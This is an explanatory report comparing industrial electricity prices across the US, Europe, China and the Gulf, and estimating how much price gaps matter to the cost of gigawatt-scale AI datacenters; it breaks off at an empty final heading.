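# Industrial electricity prices across countries and where AI datacenters are built

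## What a datacenter pays for electricity and what a large AI cluster needs

A datacenter is a building or campus full of computers. The largest ones now under construction serve artificial intelligence (AI), and each holds a cluster of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that work together. A big cluster can draw a gigawatt (GW), or a thousand megawatts (MW). According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, that is about as much as the city of Seattle uses.

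Electricity on that scale costs far more in some countries than in others. In 2025, energy-intensive industry in the European Union paid about twice as much for electricity as in the US and roughly 50% more than in China, according to *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. Even so, companies don't build all their clusters where power is cheap.

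One reason is that a datacenter seldom pays the published price. Another is that the operator needs a gigawatt available soon, at one site and at every hour, as well as a low price.

### From the power market to the bill

Large buyers usually reckon electricity in dollars per megawatt-hour ($/MWh). One cent per kilowatt-hour, the unit on most American household bills, equals $10/MWh.

An electricity bill starts with energy, the payment to generators for each megawatt-hour they produce, and adds other charges. PJM, which runs the wholesale market and high-voltage grid across 13 US states and the District of Columbia, is a good example. The market's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), broke down the average cost for 2024 and 2025, and in July it did the same for the first half of 2026.

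| Average cost to all buyers in PJM, $/MWh | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 32.59 | 49.28 | 72.68 |
| Transmission | 17.73 | 18.53 | 19.88 |
| Capacity | 3.61 | 13.09 | 19.61 |
| Ancillary services | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.63 |
| Administration | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Total | 55.52 | 82.67 | 114.50 |

Capacity payments go to power plants for promising to be available when demand peaks, whether or not they are then needed. (Ancillary services are small technical jobs such as keeping the grid's frequency steady.) Datacenters are part of the reason capacity has become so expensive. The monitor estimates that existing and forecast datacenter demand added $29.4 billion to capacity revenues over PJM's last four auctions, as Utility Dive (2026) reported.

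The "wholesale price" in international comparisons is normally the price of energy alone. In PJM in 2025, that excluded two-fifths of the cost of power delivered to the local network. Comparing energy prices alone also hides differences between markets. As Spencer and Singh (2026) point out in the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Texas has no capacity market, so generators there have to cover their costs from energy sales, with very high prices when supply runs short.

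Network charges pay for the long-distance lines in the table and for local lines, which are not in it. Large customers pay less of this per megawatt-hour than households do because they connect at high voltage and need little of the local network. Part of the charge usually depends on energy used and part on the customer's peak demand. The peak-demand part costs less per megawatt-hour when a customer's demand is steady. At a hypothetical fee of $10,000 a month for each megawatt of peak demand, a customer who draws that peak for all 730 hours of the month pays $13.70/MWh, while one whose average draw is half the peak pays $27.40/MWh. Datacenters pay relatively little per megawatt-hour under such a fee because their average load is typically 75% to 90% of their peak. They may also owe a one-time connection fee, which in some places covers only the link to the grid and in others also covers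 reinforcing lines further upstream.

Taxes and levies are the last part of the bill. Governments use them to raise revenue and to fund things like cleaner energy and security of supply, according to the European Commission's *5 things you should know about your electricity bill* (2026). Businesses can usually reclaim value-added tax or pass it on, according to the IEA, so industrial prices should include only the taxes that firms cannot recover. Energy and supply made up 63% of the bill for energy-intensive firms in the euro area in 2024, according to a European Central Bank study reported by Kiprinform.

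Governments then lower the price for favored customers. From 2026 through 2028, Germany is giving energy-intensive firms a subsidized wholesale price of 5 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, about $57/MWh at 2025 exchange rates, on roughly half their consumption. The energy-news firm Montel compares this with the $124–215/MWh that German industrial customers paid on average in 2025, but the comparison overstates the discount because firms still owe network charges on top of the wholesale price. They must also spend at least half of the subsidy on efficiency, flexible demand or renewables. Datacenter operators cannot assume that they qualify.

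### Which price a large buyer faces

The average industrial prices that statistical offices publish are at best a rough guide to what a datacenter pays. When ACER (2026), the EU agency for energy regulators, compared Europe with the United States, it defined "large" European customers as those using 70,000 to 149,999 MWh a year, whereas a gigawatt cluster uses about 7 million MWh.

The price for energy-intensive industry seems closer to what an AI datacenter pays, because an aluminum smelter, like an AI cluster, uses a lot of power all the time. But this price is low in some countries partly because of exemptions for users like smelters, which datacenters don't automatically get.

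Technology companies also sign power purchase agreements, long-term contracts to buy from a particular generator at an agreed price. These are often more financial than physical. A contracted wind farm may be hundreds of kilometers away, and when the wind drops, as Spencer and Singh explain, the grid supplies the datacenter from whatever else is running, including gas and coal. The agreed price excludes delivery and, for wind or solar, the cost of covering the hours when the contracted plant produces nothing. Agreements with nuclear plants avoid the second cost. Amazon has one for up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania.

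Where a utility has a monopoly, a public authority sets or approves the price. In the United States, a state commission decides how much revenue the utility may collect and divides that sum among classes of customer, each with its own standard tariff (Martin and Peskoe, 2025, *Extracting Profits from the Public*). Authorities can set tariffs that favor or penalize datacenters. Hydro-Québec, the provincial power company, has proposed charging datacenters above 5 MW about twice what large customers pay now, so Québec's ordinary industrial tariff would be a poor guide to what a datacenter would pay there. Virginia's regulators have approved a separate customer class for steady loads above 25 MW, with minimum payments and exit fees, starting in January 2027.

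An operator with its own gas turbines bears the cost of generating electricity instead of paying a grid price. Spencer and Singh put grid power for large industrial users at as little as $60/MWh in Texas and Louisiana. They found that onsite generation in the United States would cost more than typical grid power, even with cheap gas and very reliable turbines. With turbines available 85% of the time, they estimated that onsite power would cost $180–220/MWh.

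A gigawatt buyer in the United States may well pay none of these prices, because very large customers often negotiate a special contract with the utility. In most states, the commission must approve the contract. Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 commission proceedings on such contracts with datacenters and found that regulators readily granted requests for confidentiality and often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. In Wisconsin, the utility Alliant Energy requested custom rates for a Meta campus in a document so heavily redacted that the public could not see even how much energy the site would use, Wisconsin Public Radio reported.

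Martin and Peskoe suspect that many of these secret prices are too low and that other customers make up the difference. In one documented case, Duke Energy offered a large customer a discount worth $325 million and planned to recover the money from its other customers, which became public only because a competitor sued. But that dispute was over supply to small non-profit utilities. Martin and Peskoe concede that a utility could also overcharge a wealthy new customer, though they think this would be unlikely to attract datacenters. Outsiders can't check whether datacenters pay too little or too much, so analysts use a proxy. For a 2026 cost model, the research group Epoch AI took the average industrial price in each US state in 2024, weighted it by the number of datacenter projects there, and arrived at $83.40/MWh.

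### How much energy a cluster uses

Getting from the size of a cluster to its yearly consumption takes three numbers. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, which means servers, storage and network switches as well as the GPUs. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the electricity entering the datacenter divided by the electricity that the computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, cooling and losses add a quarter. The utilization rate is the average power that the equipment draws as a share of its rated maximum. With 8,760 hours in a year:

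**yearly energy = IT power × PUE × utilization × 8,760 hours**

*AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the electricity bill for a cluster of 20,480 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each GPU is rated at 700 watts, but its share of the processors, memory, switches and storage around it raises the figure to 1,389 watts, so the cluster's IT power is 28.4 MW. Assuming 80% utilization and a PUE of 1.25, the average draw from the grid is also 28.4 MW (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), or about 249,000 MWh a year. At $83/MWh, the paper's figure for the average US tariff, the bill is $20.7 million a year.

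That was in March 2024. Epoch AI's 2026 model has 1 GW of IT power, 35 times as much, with a PUE of 1.14 and 71% utilization. The same formula gives 1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours, or about 7.1 million MWh a year.

A datacenter's energy bill depends on its average power use, but the developer has to find a site that can supply its peak demand. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.4 at full load when it estimates the total power demand of planned sites. At that PUE, a datacenter with 1 GW of IT power can need 1.4 GW at its peak, compared with a yearly average of about 0.8 GW in the cost model.

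### Firm power and time to power

Firm power is electricity that a customer can rely on at every hour, whatever the weather. Datacenter operators typically aim for 99.999% to 99.9999% uptime, which allows about five minutes to half a minute of interruption a year. Few grids are that reliable, but Spencer and Singh judge that even the weaker grids in rich countries are adequate if the datacenter has batteries and backup generators. Reaching this uptime without a grid is much harder. A gas turbine is available for only 85% to 95% of the year, so a firm gigawatt takes 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, and a fault on a single gas pipeline could still stop all of them at once.

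Pausing an AI cluster when electricity is expensive wastes more money than it saves, because the chips cost far more than the electricity and sit idle during the pause.

For the same reason, negative prices are of limited use to a large AI cluster. According to the IEA, wholesale prices in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain were below zero in about 6% of hours in 2025, or about 525 hours, meaning that generators were paying to get rid of their output. A cluster that ran only then would stand idle for the other 8,235 hours, and its owner would still owe network charges and taxes for the hours it ran. The IEA interprets negative prices as a sign that the system has too few batteries and adjustable customers to absorb the surplus when demand is low and generation is abundant. Surplus solar power on a Sunday in May doesn't help a cluster that still needs a gigawatt on a windless evening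 in January. A low yearly average price can hide the same pattern, because long gluts can offset periods of scarcity. An average price also doesn't show whether the lines into a particular county have room for another gigawatt.

Flexibility benefits a datacenter mainly by helping it get connected to the grid sooner. Spencer and Singh report that if datacenters could cut their demand in 0.1% to 1% of hours, roughly 9 to 88 hours a year, existing power systems would have room for all the new datacenter capacity that the IEA expects through 2035. A grid operator can offer a faster connection to a customer who accepts these interruptions. Spencer and Singh think this would appeal to datacenter operators more than payment would.

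Time to power is the wait between choosing a site and having enough electricity there to run the cluster. Developers can build a datacenter in one to two years, but supplying it with electricity takes longer. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) put the delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines at roughly two to six years. Onsite gas has become a less reliable way to avoid the queue, because some turbine buyers now wait five years or more, and Spencer and Singh doubt that it is always faster. Where the wait is long, low-priced electricity arrives years after the chips do.

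### Distance from users

Most AI computing does not have to be done near its users, so datacenters can use cheap power in remote places.

Training, which builds a model by running huge amounts of data through the cluster, takes weeks or months, and no user is waiting for a reply. Patel and colleagues concluded that companies could put training clusters almost anywhere that made economic sense, subject to rules on where data may be kept. But the chips have to be near each other. In 2024, the rule of thumb was to keep each rack within 30 meters of the core of the cluster's network, which is a large part of why a single site needs so much power. Companies can split a training run between sites to use spare power at each, but Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would remain the norm for the next two years, because individual datacenters are growing fast enough to hold the largest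 runs.

Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Distance usually adds little to the time users wait. In Epoch AI's calculation, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York and around four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model that writes 100 words a second needs ten seconds for a thousand-word answer. Long written answers are the most favorable case for this calculation. A distant site would cause more delay for a service that exchanges many short messages with its user, and even a short delay matters for uses such as self-driving cars and AI-driven video games. Some governments also restrict where companies may keep data, which can hold a workload in a country with expensive power however fast the network is.

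Most of the biggest AI sites in the United States are near a city, even though none of this requires them to be. Spencer and Singh found 19 of 21 within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. That is a wide radius, and the sites are probably there more for substations and construction workers than for low latency.

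## What published prices show for the United States, China, Europe and the Gulf

Each year the IEA estimates what energy-intensive industry pays for delivered electricity. Its estimates for 2024 were $63/MWh in the United States, $77 in China, $115 in the European Union and $47 in Norway, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The EU price rose by about 7% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), which left the gaps with the United States and China about as wide as in 2024. The gaps were much smaller in 2019, when EU industry paid about 50% more than US industry and 20% more than Chinese industry, according to the IEA's *Prices*.

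In this comparison, the US price is for Texas alone and the Chinese price is for Inner Mongolia alone, a coal-rich region in the north, according to a chart note in the IEA's *Electricity 2025* (2025). The European prices are for plants that use more than 150,000 MWh a year, and the IEA deducts the largest compensation for carbon costs that such a plant could claim. Datacenters can't count on that compensation. In Germany, only about 350 companies are eligible. The IEA is therefore comparing European industry after state aid with industry in two places where power is cheap.

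ACER's *Average nominal electricity end-used price evolution for industrial sector* (2026) makes a broader comparison. It uses the national average from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US federal agency for energy statistics, and the prices that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collects for large firms. In 2024 the prices were $81/MWh in the United States and $161/MWh in the EU. Both are well above the IEA's figures, but the EU price is again about twice the US price.

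### Prices since 2022

The table compares both industrial measures with wholesale prices. Euro prices are converted to dollars at each year's average exchange rate, and the 2025 industrial averages cover only January to June. Wholesale prices for 2023 and 2024 and the EU's energy-intensive prices for 2022 and 2023 were calculated backward from percentage changes published by the IEA.

| Region | Year | Wholesale, $/MWh | Industrial average, $/MWh | Energy-intensive industry, $/MWh |
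|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 | | 83 | |
| United States | 2023 | 48 | 80 | |
| United States | 2024 | 38 | 81 | 63 (Texas) |
| United States | 2025 | 50 | 84 | |
| European Union | 2022 | | 226 | 181 |
| European Union | 2023 | 108 | 204 | 121 |
| European Union | 2024 | 86 | 161 | 115 |
| European Union | 2025 | 95 | 171 | |
| China | 2022 | | 92 | 72 (Inner Mongolia) |
| China | 2023 | | | 74 (Inner Mongolia) |
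| China | 2024 | | | 73–77 (Inner Mongolia) |
| China (three provinces) | 2026 | | 71–87 | |
| Gulf (Riyadh and Abu Dhabi) | 2026 | | 50–70 | |

Wholesale prices fell by around 20% in both the EU and the United States in 2024, according to the IEA's *Wholesale electricity prices fell further in 2024 as energy commodity costs declined*. They rose again in 2025, by about 10% in the EU and 30% in the United States, as gas became more expensive. The industry association Eurelectric gives similar levels for Europe, with averages of $105/MWh for 2023 and $89/MWh for 2024 (reported in Balkan Green Energy News, 2025).

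The EU's wholesale price in 2025 was $45/MWh above the US price, but its average industrial price was $87/MWh higher. More expensive generation therefore accounts for only about half of this gap. Network charges, taxes and levies presumably make up much of the rest, along with supply contracts that firms signed when prices were higher. The gap for large customers may be wider, because the EIA's average includes small factories, which usually pay more per megawatt-hour than large ones.

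### How gas drives the gap

In most wholesale markets, every generator running in a given hour earns the price bid by the most expensive plant needed to meet demand. In Europe, that plant is often gas-fired, especially in the evening.

In *European electricity prices and costs*, the energy think tank Ember estimates the cost of electricity from such a plant by assuming that it turns half the energy in its fuel into electricity, emits 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and costs €2/MWh to operate and maintain. European gas averaged €36/MWh in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Gas and electricity market reports*, and the IEA put carbon permits at about €75 a tonne. At those prices, the plant would have spent €72 on gas, €28 on permits and €2 on upkeep for each megawatt-hour of electricity, a total of €102, or about $115.

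Gas costs roughly a third as much in the United States as in Europe, according to ACER's *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026), and most American power plants pay nothing for carbon. The same plant would spend about $29 there. Average wholesale prices differed by less than these plant costs, partly because cheaper plants set the European price in many hours. Every €10/MWh increase in the price of gas adds €20/MWh to the cost of electricity from the plant.

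This happened in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Europe lost much of its Russian pipeline gas. Supplies of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which travels by ship, were already tight, and Europe's nuclear and hydroelectric plants were producing little. On ACER's measure, the EU's industrial price rose from $147/MWh in 2021 to $226 in 2022. The US price rose only from $72 to $83 because American generators burn domestic gas.

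Electricity prices rose most for the largest European users. The IEA found that in 2022, energy-intensive firms paid 160% more than in 2019, while medium-sized users paid 80% more and small ones 60% more. Smaller firms tended to have steadier tariffs, which delayed price increases but did not always prevent them. In France, prices for businesses using 2,000 to 20,000 MWh a year rose 77% in 2023, when prices for the largest users were already falling.

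European prices have not returned to their old level, and in 2024 energy-intensive industry still paid 65% more than in 2019. Europe has replaced much of its Russian gas with LNG, which it has to compete with Asia to buy. By 2025, LNG made up 45% of Europe's gas imports.

The next shock came in early 2026, when war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz and temporarily cut the world's LNG supply by almost 20%. In the second quarter, average wholesale electricity prices in the EU and Japan were more than 30% higher than a year earlier, while the US average was almost unchanged, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). Before the war, traders had expected EU prices in 2026 to match those of 2025.

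Some American buyers also paid more in 2026. In the PJM market, energy prices were almost 50% higher in the first half of the year than in 2025 as a whole. But the overseas gas shock raised costs far more in Europe than in the United States, and it was the second gas shock in four years to do so. An operator planning to run a cluster in Europe for a decade would have to allow for another.

### Differences within Europe and the United States

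Wholesale electricity in parts of Europe is as cheap as in the United States. In 2025, it averaged $45/MWh in the Nordic countries, slightly below the US average, but $70 in France and $100 in Germany, according to the IEA. Spain averaged about $75, according to the data site euenergy.live, and the European Commission's figure for Italy was equivalent to $131.

The cheaper markets have a lot of hydroelectric, nuclear, wind or solar power, so gas plants set the price less often. Spain has changed the most. Gas set the Spanish price in about 52% of hours in 2021 but only 9% in the first five months of 2026, according to an Ember analysis that pv Europe reported. When the Hormuz crisis began, the price of electricity for delivery the following year rose by about 25% in Italy and hardly moved in Spain. In March, wholesale power cost €143/MWh (about $162 at 2025 exchange rates) in Italy and €42/MWh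 (about $47) in Spain.

Gas was already a major cause of rising electricity prices in Europe in 2025, before the crisis. Ember's *European Electricity Review 2026* (2026) attributes that year's increases in 21 EU countries to price spikes in the hours when gas use peaked.

Electricity prices can rise sharply from one year to the next, even in cheap markets. In January 2026, Nordic contracts for the rest of the year were trading near $70/MWh, more than 50% above the 2025 average.

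Delivered prices vary just as widely. ACER compared the prices industrial customers paid in three US states and three EU countries in the first half of 2025. At that year's exchange rate, they were $64/MWh in Texas, $95 in New York, $96 in Sweden, $182 in Italy, $199 in California and $212 in Germany. Electricity in Sweden cost about the same as in New York and less than half as much as in California. None of the three EU countries had a price as low as Texas's, although the IEA's 2024 price for heavy industry in Norway was lower than its price for Texas.

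### Whether China is cheaper than the United States

Published comparisons disagree about whether industrial electricity is cheaper in China or the United States. Patel and colleagues put average industrial tariffs for 2022 at $92/MWh in China, $83 in the United States, $180 in the EU, $211 in Ireland and $235 in the United Kingdom. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, uses $60 for China and $90 for the United States. For 2024, China is more expensive than the United States in the IEA's comparison but cheaper in ACER's.

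The IEA and ACER seem to conflict because they compare the same Chinese price with different US prices. Both use the IEA's price for Inner Mongolia, $73–77, which is higher than the Texas price the IEA compares it with ($63) but lower than the US average ACER uses ($81).

Patel and colleagues and ChinaTalk differ mainly on the price in China, by $32/MWh. The exchange rate explains little of this gap, since $92/MWh in 2022 was about 0.62 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which would be $88/MWh at the early-2026 rate of roughly seven yuan to the dollar. The choice of year doesn't seem to matter much either, because the Inner Mongolian price barely changed between 2022 and 2024.

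The province matters far more. China replaced fixed industrial tariffs in 2021. Large users can now trade in their province's wholesale market or pay a "proxy price", which means a company buys electricity for them and adds regulated network fees and government surcharges. Proxy prices are highest on the coast and low in the northern coal regions and the southwest, which has plentiful hydroelectric power. According to the IEA, the price in coastal Guangdong was twice that in Yunnan, in the southwest, from January to September 2025.

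In October 2025, large industrial users on a 110-kilovolt connection in most of Shaanxi, an inland province, paid 0.489 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or $70/MWh, plus 32 yuan a month for each kilowatt of peak demand, according to the official price list from State Grid Shaanxi (2025), the provincial grid company. For a customer whose average draw is 80% of its peak, the demand charge adds about $8/MWh, bringing the total to $78/MWh. The same calculation with the February 2026 prices gives $95/MWh (State Grid Shaanxi, 2026). The increase came from the cost of buying power and running the system, as network charges did not change.

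Prices for the largest users, on 220-kilovolt connections, also vary. In Guangdong's outlying cities, they were just under $90/MWh in February 2026, according to a Shantou government list (2026), and $81 in April, according to a later list. In Henan, in central China, the August price was $98, according to the Pingdingshan government.

These prices include 13% value-added tax, which a business can normally reclaim. Without it, the 2026 prices are $71/MWh in Guangdong in April, $84 in Shaanxi and $87 in Henan, the range in the table. If the $92 that Patel and colleagues use also includes the tax, the comparable price is $81, almost the same as their US figure.

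ChinaTalk's $60 is below all of these and looks too low for a national average, though it would be plausible for a cheap inland province. If Guangdong's price is about $80 including tax, the IEA's two-to-one ratio suggests roughly $40 in Yunnan.

The comparison is less exact because the prices are calculated differently. The EIA divides utilities' revenue by the electricity they sold, so its average reflects discounts, while the Chinese lists show what a customer pays without a special deal. The Chinese prices also vary by time of day. In Shaanxi in February, the energy price was $127/MWh in peak hours and $47/MWh at night, so a cluster that runs around the clock pays a mixture of the two.

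On this evidence, industrial users in China and the United States pay similar electricity prices on average. China looks much cheaper only when a cheap province such as Inner Mongolia is compared with the US average, and prices in Texas are about the same as in Inner Mongolia.

### Gulf tariffs and solar bids

Industrial customers in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi pay about $50–70/MWh, according to *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* (Majed, 2026), an article for the consultancy Oxford Economics. That is much less than in most of Europe but similar to the Texas price of $64/MWh.

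The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* gives a much higher price, about $110/MWh before the 2026 war. The difference may come from customer size. The same article puts prices in parts of Europe at $250–400/MWh, well above ACER's German average for large industry, which suggests that its figures are for smaller businesses. Exchange rates can't explain the difference, because the Saudi and Emirati currencies are pegged to the dollar. Majed's range is probably closer to what a large cluster would pay, although it is a rounded estimate for two cities.

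Gulf tariffs are low partly because governments subsidize energy. A state that owns gas fields can sell gas to power plants for less than the export price. At the 50% efficiency used in Ember's method, a plant that pays $10/MWh for gas, instead of the roughly $40 Europe paid in 2025, saves $60 per MWh of electricity. The state gives up the extra export income, so the tariff depends on its policy as well as on the cost of generation.

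Korea and Taiwan also have subsidized tariffs. According to Patel and colleagues, customers there paid $100–120/MWh in 2022 only because state-owned utilities absorbed another $30–40/MWh, and Korea's utility lost $24 billion that year. Such a tariff protects buyers from a sudden rise in fuel costs for as long as the government is willing to pay.

The war has raised doubts about whether Gulf power will stay cheap. The Next Web reported that "UAE gas prices jumped 30% for consumers" in April 2026. "Gas" here most likely means petrol, since oil prices had also risen by more than half. The report is therefore weak evidence that power plants were paying more for natural gas, and even weaker evidence that industrial tariffs had risen.

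Solar auctions in the Gulf, also cited as a sign of cheap electricity, have drawn record-low bids, including those Majed notes for an 1,800 MW phase of Dubai's Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum solar park. Like the price in any solar purchase agreement, a winning bid leaves out delivery and the cost of power at night.

Suppose solar power at $20/MWh provides 30% of a cluster's electricity and gas plants provide the rest at $60/MWh. The average is $48/MWh before network charges, more than twice the solar price. Without a lot of storage, someone also has to build enough gas capacity to run the whole cluster after dark, so the solar panels save fuel but don't replace the gas plants.

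### What a single buyer might pay

Two companies in the same country can pay very different prices in the same year, partly because some hedge by fixing their price in advance. Published wholesale prices don't reflect hedging, according to a note to Ember's *European wholesale electricity price data*. A European buyer who had fixed its price in 2025 would have avoided most of the 2026 increase, while one buying day by day would have paid all of it. During heatwaves that June, prices in several European markets differed by $600/MWh between midday and evening, according to the IEA.

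Special contracts are another reason, and ChinaTalk expects them to bring datacenters in both China and the United States below its average prices.

Governments can create even larger differences. In Italy, a scheme approved in November 2025 offers selected industries electricity at €65/MWh, about $73, for three years. Companies compete for a limited amount and must build new renewable capacity in return. The IEA reports that about 2,000 energy-intensive companies in Germany were paying €70–110/MWh, or $79–124, even before a subsidized price began in 2026. Large German industrial customers paid an average of $212/MWh in the first half of 2025, according to ACER. Exemptions from network charges and levies probably account for much of that difference, so a German datacenter that uses as much power as a chemical plant could still pay nearly twice as much.

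## What cost models say a price gap is worth

In the first half of 2025, large industrial customers in the EU paid $87/MWh more than the average industrial customer in the United States. How much this gap matters to a company building an AI cluster depends on electricity's share of the cluster's total cost and on how much the company would lose by waiting for a cheaper site.

### The power bill of a gigawatt cluster

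In Epoch AI's 2026 model, a typical datacenter with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes that a large US technology company owns and runs the datacenter, that all its electricity comes from the grid, and that all its servers are Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, racks that each link 72 GPUs. The total covers running costs such as energy, maintenance and staff, plus a yearly charge for the equipment and buildings. Epoch AI calculates this charge by multiplying the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, the yearly payment that repays each dollar with interest over the asset's life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year. It is 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer.

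The cluster uses about 7.09 million MWh a year. At $83.40/MWh, its electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total cost. Each extra $10/MWh adds about $71 million. The table applies the same calculation to larger price gaps, holding all other costs constant.

| Increase in electricity price | Extra cost per year, $ million | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10/MWh | 71 | 0.8% |
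| $50/MWh | 355 | 4.2% |
| $83.40/MWh (the price doubles) | 591 | 7.0% |
| $87/MWh (US average to EU average, early 2025) | 617 | 7.3% |
| $148/MWh (Texas to Germany, early 2025) | 1,049 | 12.3% |

These percentages depend on how long the equipment lasts. If the owner has to replace it after three years, Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year and electricity's share falls to 4.5%. If it lasts seven years, the total is about $7 billion a year and electricity's share is 8.4%. The $6 billion difference is almost six times the added cost of paying German instead of Texan power prices.

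*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study of datacenters in space, also estimates the cost of one on Earth for comparison. It assumes newer B300 GPUs, electricity at $87/MWh, a PUE of 1.35 and 80% utilization, and puts the total cost at $2.37 for each hour that one GPU is available. On those assumptions, a GPU and its share of the other equipment use 2.06 kWh in that hour, which costs $0.18, or 7.6% of the total. This is close to Epoch AI's 7%.

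### Why a landlord cares more than a chip owner

Electricity matters far more in a 2026 model by the consultancy McKinsey of a 100 MW AI datacenter whose owner rents space to tenants, who bring their own chips. Over its lifetime, the datacenter costs about $200 to build and run for each MWh it uses in eastern China, and nearly $380 in London.

Utilities make up 55% of the Chinese figure, or $110/MWh. That is well above the $71–87 in published Chinese tariffs, perhaps because it includes water and expected price rises. McKinsey puts London's electricity price at 1.9 times the Chinese one, which would add about $99/MWh. This is a little over half of the $180 gap, roughly in line with McKinsey's estimate of nearly 60%. Across all five places studied, including Northern Virginia, Singapore and northern Sweden, utilities account for almost 30% of the variation in cost. Power and cooling equipment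 accounts for about as much, because Singapore's heat requires more cooling and Chinese factories make the equipment cheaply.

McKinsey and Epoch AI get such different shares because Epoch AI divides the electricity bill by the total cost, including chips, while McKinsey leaves the chips out. Nishball and colleagues' breakdown allows both calculations for the same datacenter.

| Cost per MWh of electricity used | Without IT equipment | With IT equipment |
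|---|---|---|
| Total | $277 | $1,151 |
| Electricity | $87 | $87 |
| Electricity's share | 31% | 8% |

The first total is within McKinsey's range, and the second is close to the $1,200/MWh implied by Epoch AI's figures. A company's total cost for the same chips would be about 17% higher in London than in eastern China, while its landlord's total cost would be 90% higher.

The same increase in power prices takes a larger share of a landlord's revenue than of a chip owner's. According to McKinsey, large tenants pay about $150–200 a month per kilowatt. At Epoch AI's rate of use, an extra $50/MWh costs about $30 a month per kilowatt, which is 15–20% of the rent. A chip owner who rents out computing for $12 billion a year per GW would lose only 3% of its revenue. McKinsey also finds that rents vary less from place to place than costs do, so landlords in expensive places can't simply charge more.

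Many leases may pass the power bill on to the tenant, who owns the chips. The landlord then has less reason to avoid expensive electricity, as long as tenants will still come.

### Cheap power and less efficient chips

The comparison so far is between datacenters with the same chips, but export controls limit which chips Chinese datacenters can buy. ChinaTalk compares two 400 MW datacenters over three years, an American one with GB200 systems and a Chinese one with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. After cooling, ordinary processors and storage, each site has about 312 MW left for these systems. A CloudMatrix draws about 600 kW and a GB200 system 145 kW, so the Chinese site has enough power for 520 systems and the American site for 2,154.

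AI chips often sit idle waiting for data from memory. ChinaTalk therefore estimates usable computing from memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the chips, and assumes 200 calculations per byte. The Chinese site delivers about 128,000 petaFLOPS (quadrillions of calculations a second) and the American site about 248,000.

Both sites run at 60% of capacity and use 6.3 million MWh over the three years. That electricity costs about $378 million at ChinaTalk's assumed Chinese price of $60/MWh and $568 million at its assumed US price of $90/MWh, so the Chinese site saves a third. ChinaTalk rounds the bills to $350 million and just under $600 million, which makes the saving look like nearly 40%.

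The American site, with Nvidia's chips, does 1.94 times as much computing with the same energy, so power at $60/MWh in China costs as much per unit of computing as power at about $116/MWh would at the American site. To match American power at $90/MWh, Chinese power would have to cost about $46/MWh, a price perhaps found only in provinces like Yunnan.

Even with free electricity, the Chinese site in ChinaTalk's comparison would cost more per unit of computing power than the American one. ChinaTalk's figures for construction, hardware, power and staff add up to about $7.0 billion in China and $10.4 billion in the United States, or $54,500 and $41,700 per petaFLOPS. Without a power bill, the Chinese site would still cost $51,600 per petaFLOPS. These totals omit networking between racks and are probably too low, but more expensive hardware would make electricity an even smaller share of the total.

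The cost of Huawei's inefficiency depends on the work. Its CloudMatrix system has a higher peak speed than Nvidia's GB200 system, 300 petaFLOPS against 180 according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, but uses about four times the power. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated that it needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's system per unit of peak computing, 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.2 times as much per unit of memory capacity. On those measures, paying $60/MWh to run Huawei's system in China is equivalent to paying $150, $114 or $72 to run Nvidia's. China's cheaper power outweighs the inefficiency only for a job limited by memory capacity. Patel, Nishball and Xie consider the extra power use tolerable because China is short of chips, not electricity.

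ChinaTalk also considers the H200, an older Nvidia chip that the US government has agreed to let China buy. With H200s, the Chinese site would deliver about 227,000 petaFLOPS, and $60/MWh would be equivalent to only $66. ChinaTalk concludes that China would then get about as much computing per dollar as the United States, but its own numbers don't support this. The H200 hardware costs $13.8 billion, compared with $5.6 billion for the American site's GB200s. With other costs included, each petaFLOPS would cost about 76% more in China.

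Huawei lists its newer Atlas 950 as having 64 chips in a cabinet that uses about 100 kW. If the listed bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second is for each chip, the cabinet uses less power per unit of memory bandwidth than CloudMatrix, but still 1.55 times as much as the GB200 system. Paying $60/MWh to run it is then equivalent to paying $93/MWh to run the GB200. But the cabinet's peak is 31.1 petaFLOPS in the 16-bit number format that ChinaTalk assumes for training, and in ChinaTalk's calculation its memory could support more computation than that. With computation as the limit, $60 is equivalent to about $153. Neither figure includes power for the separate network cabinets. The comparison also favors Huawei because Nvidia has newer chips than the GB200, and the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

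### What it is worth to open sooner

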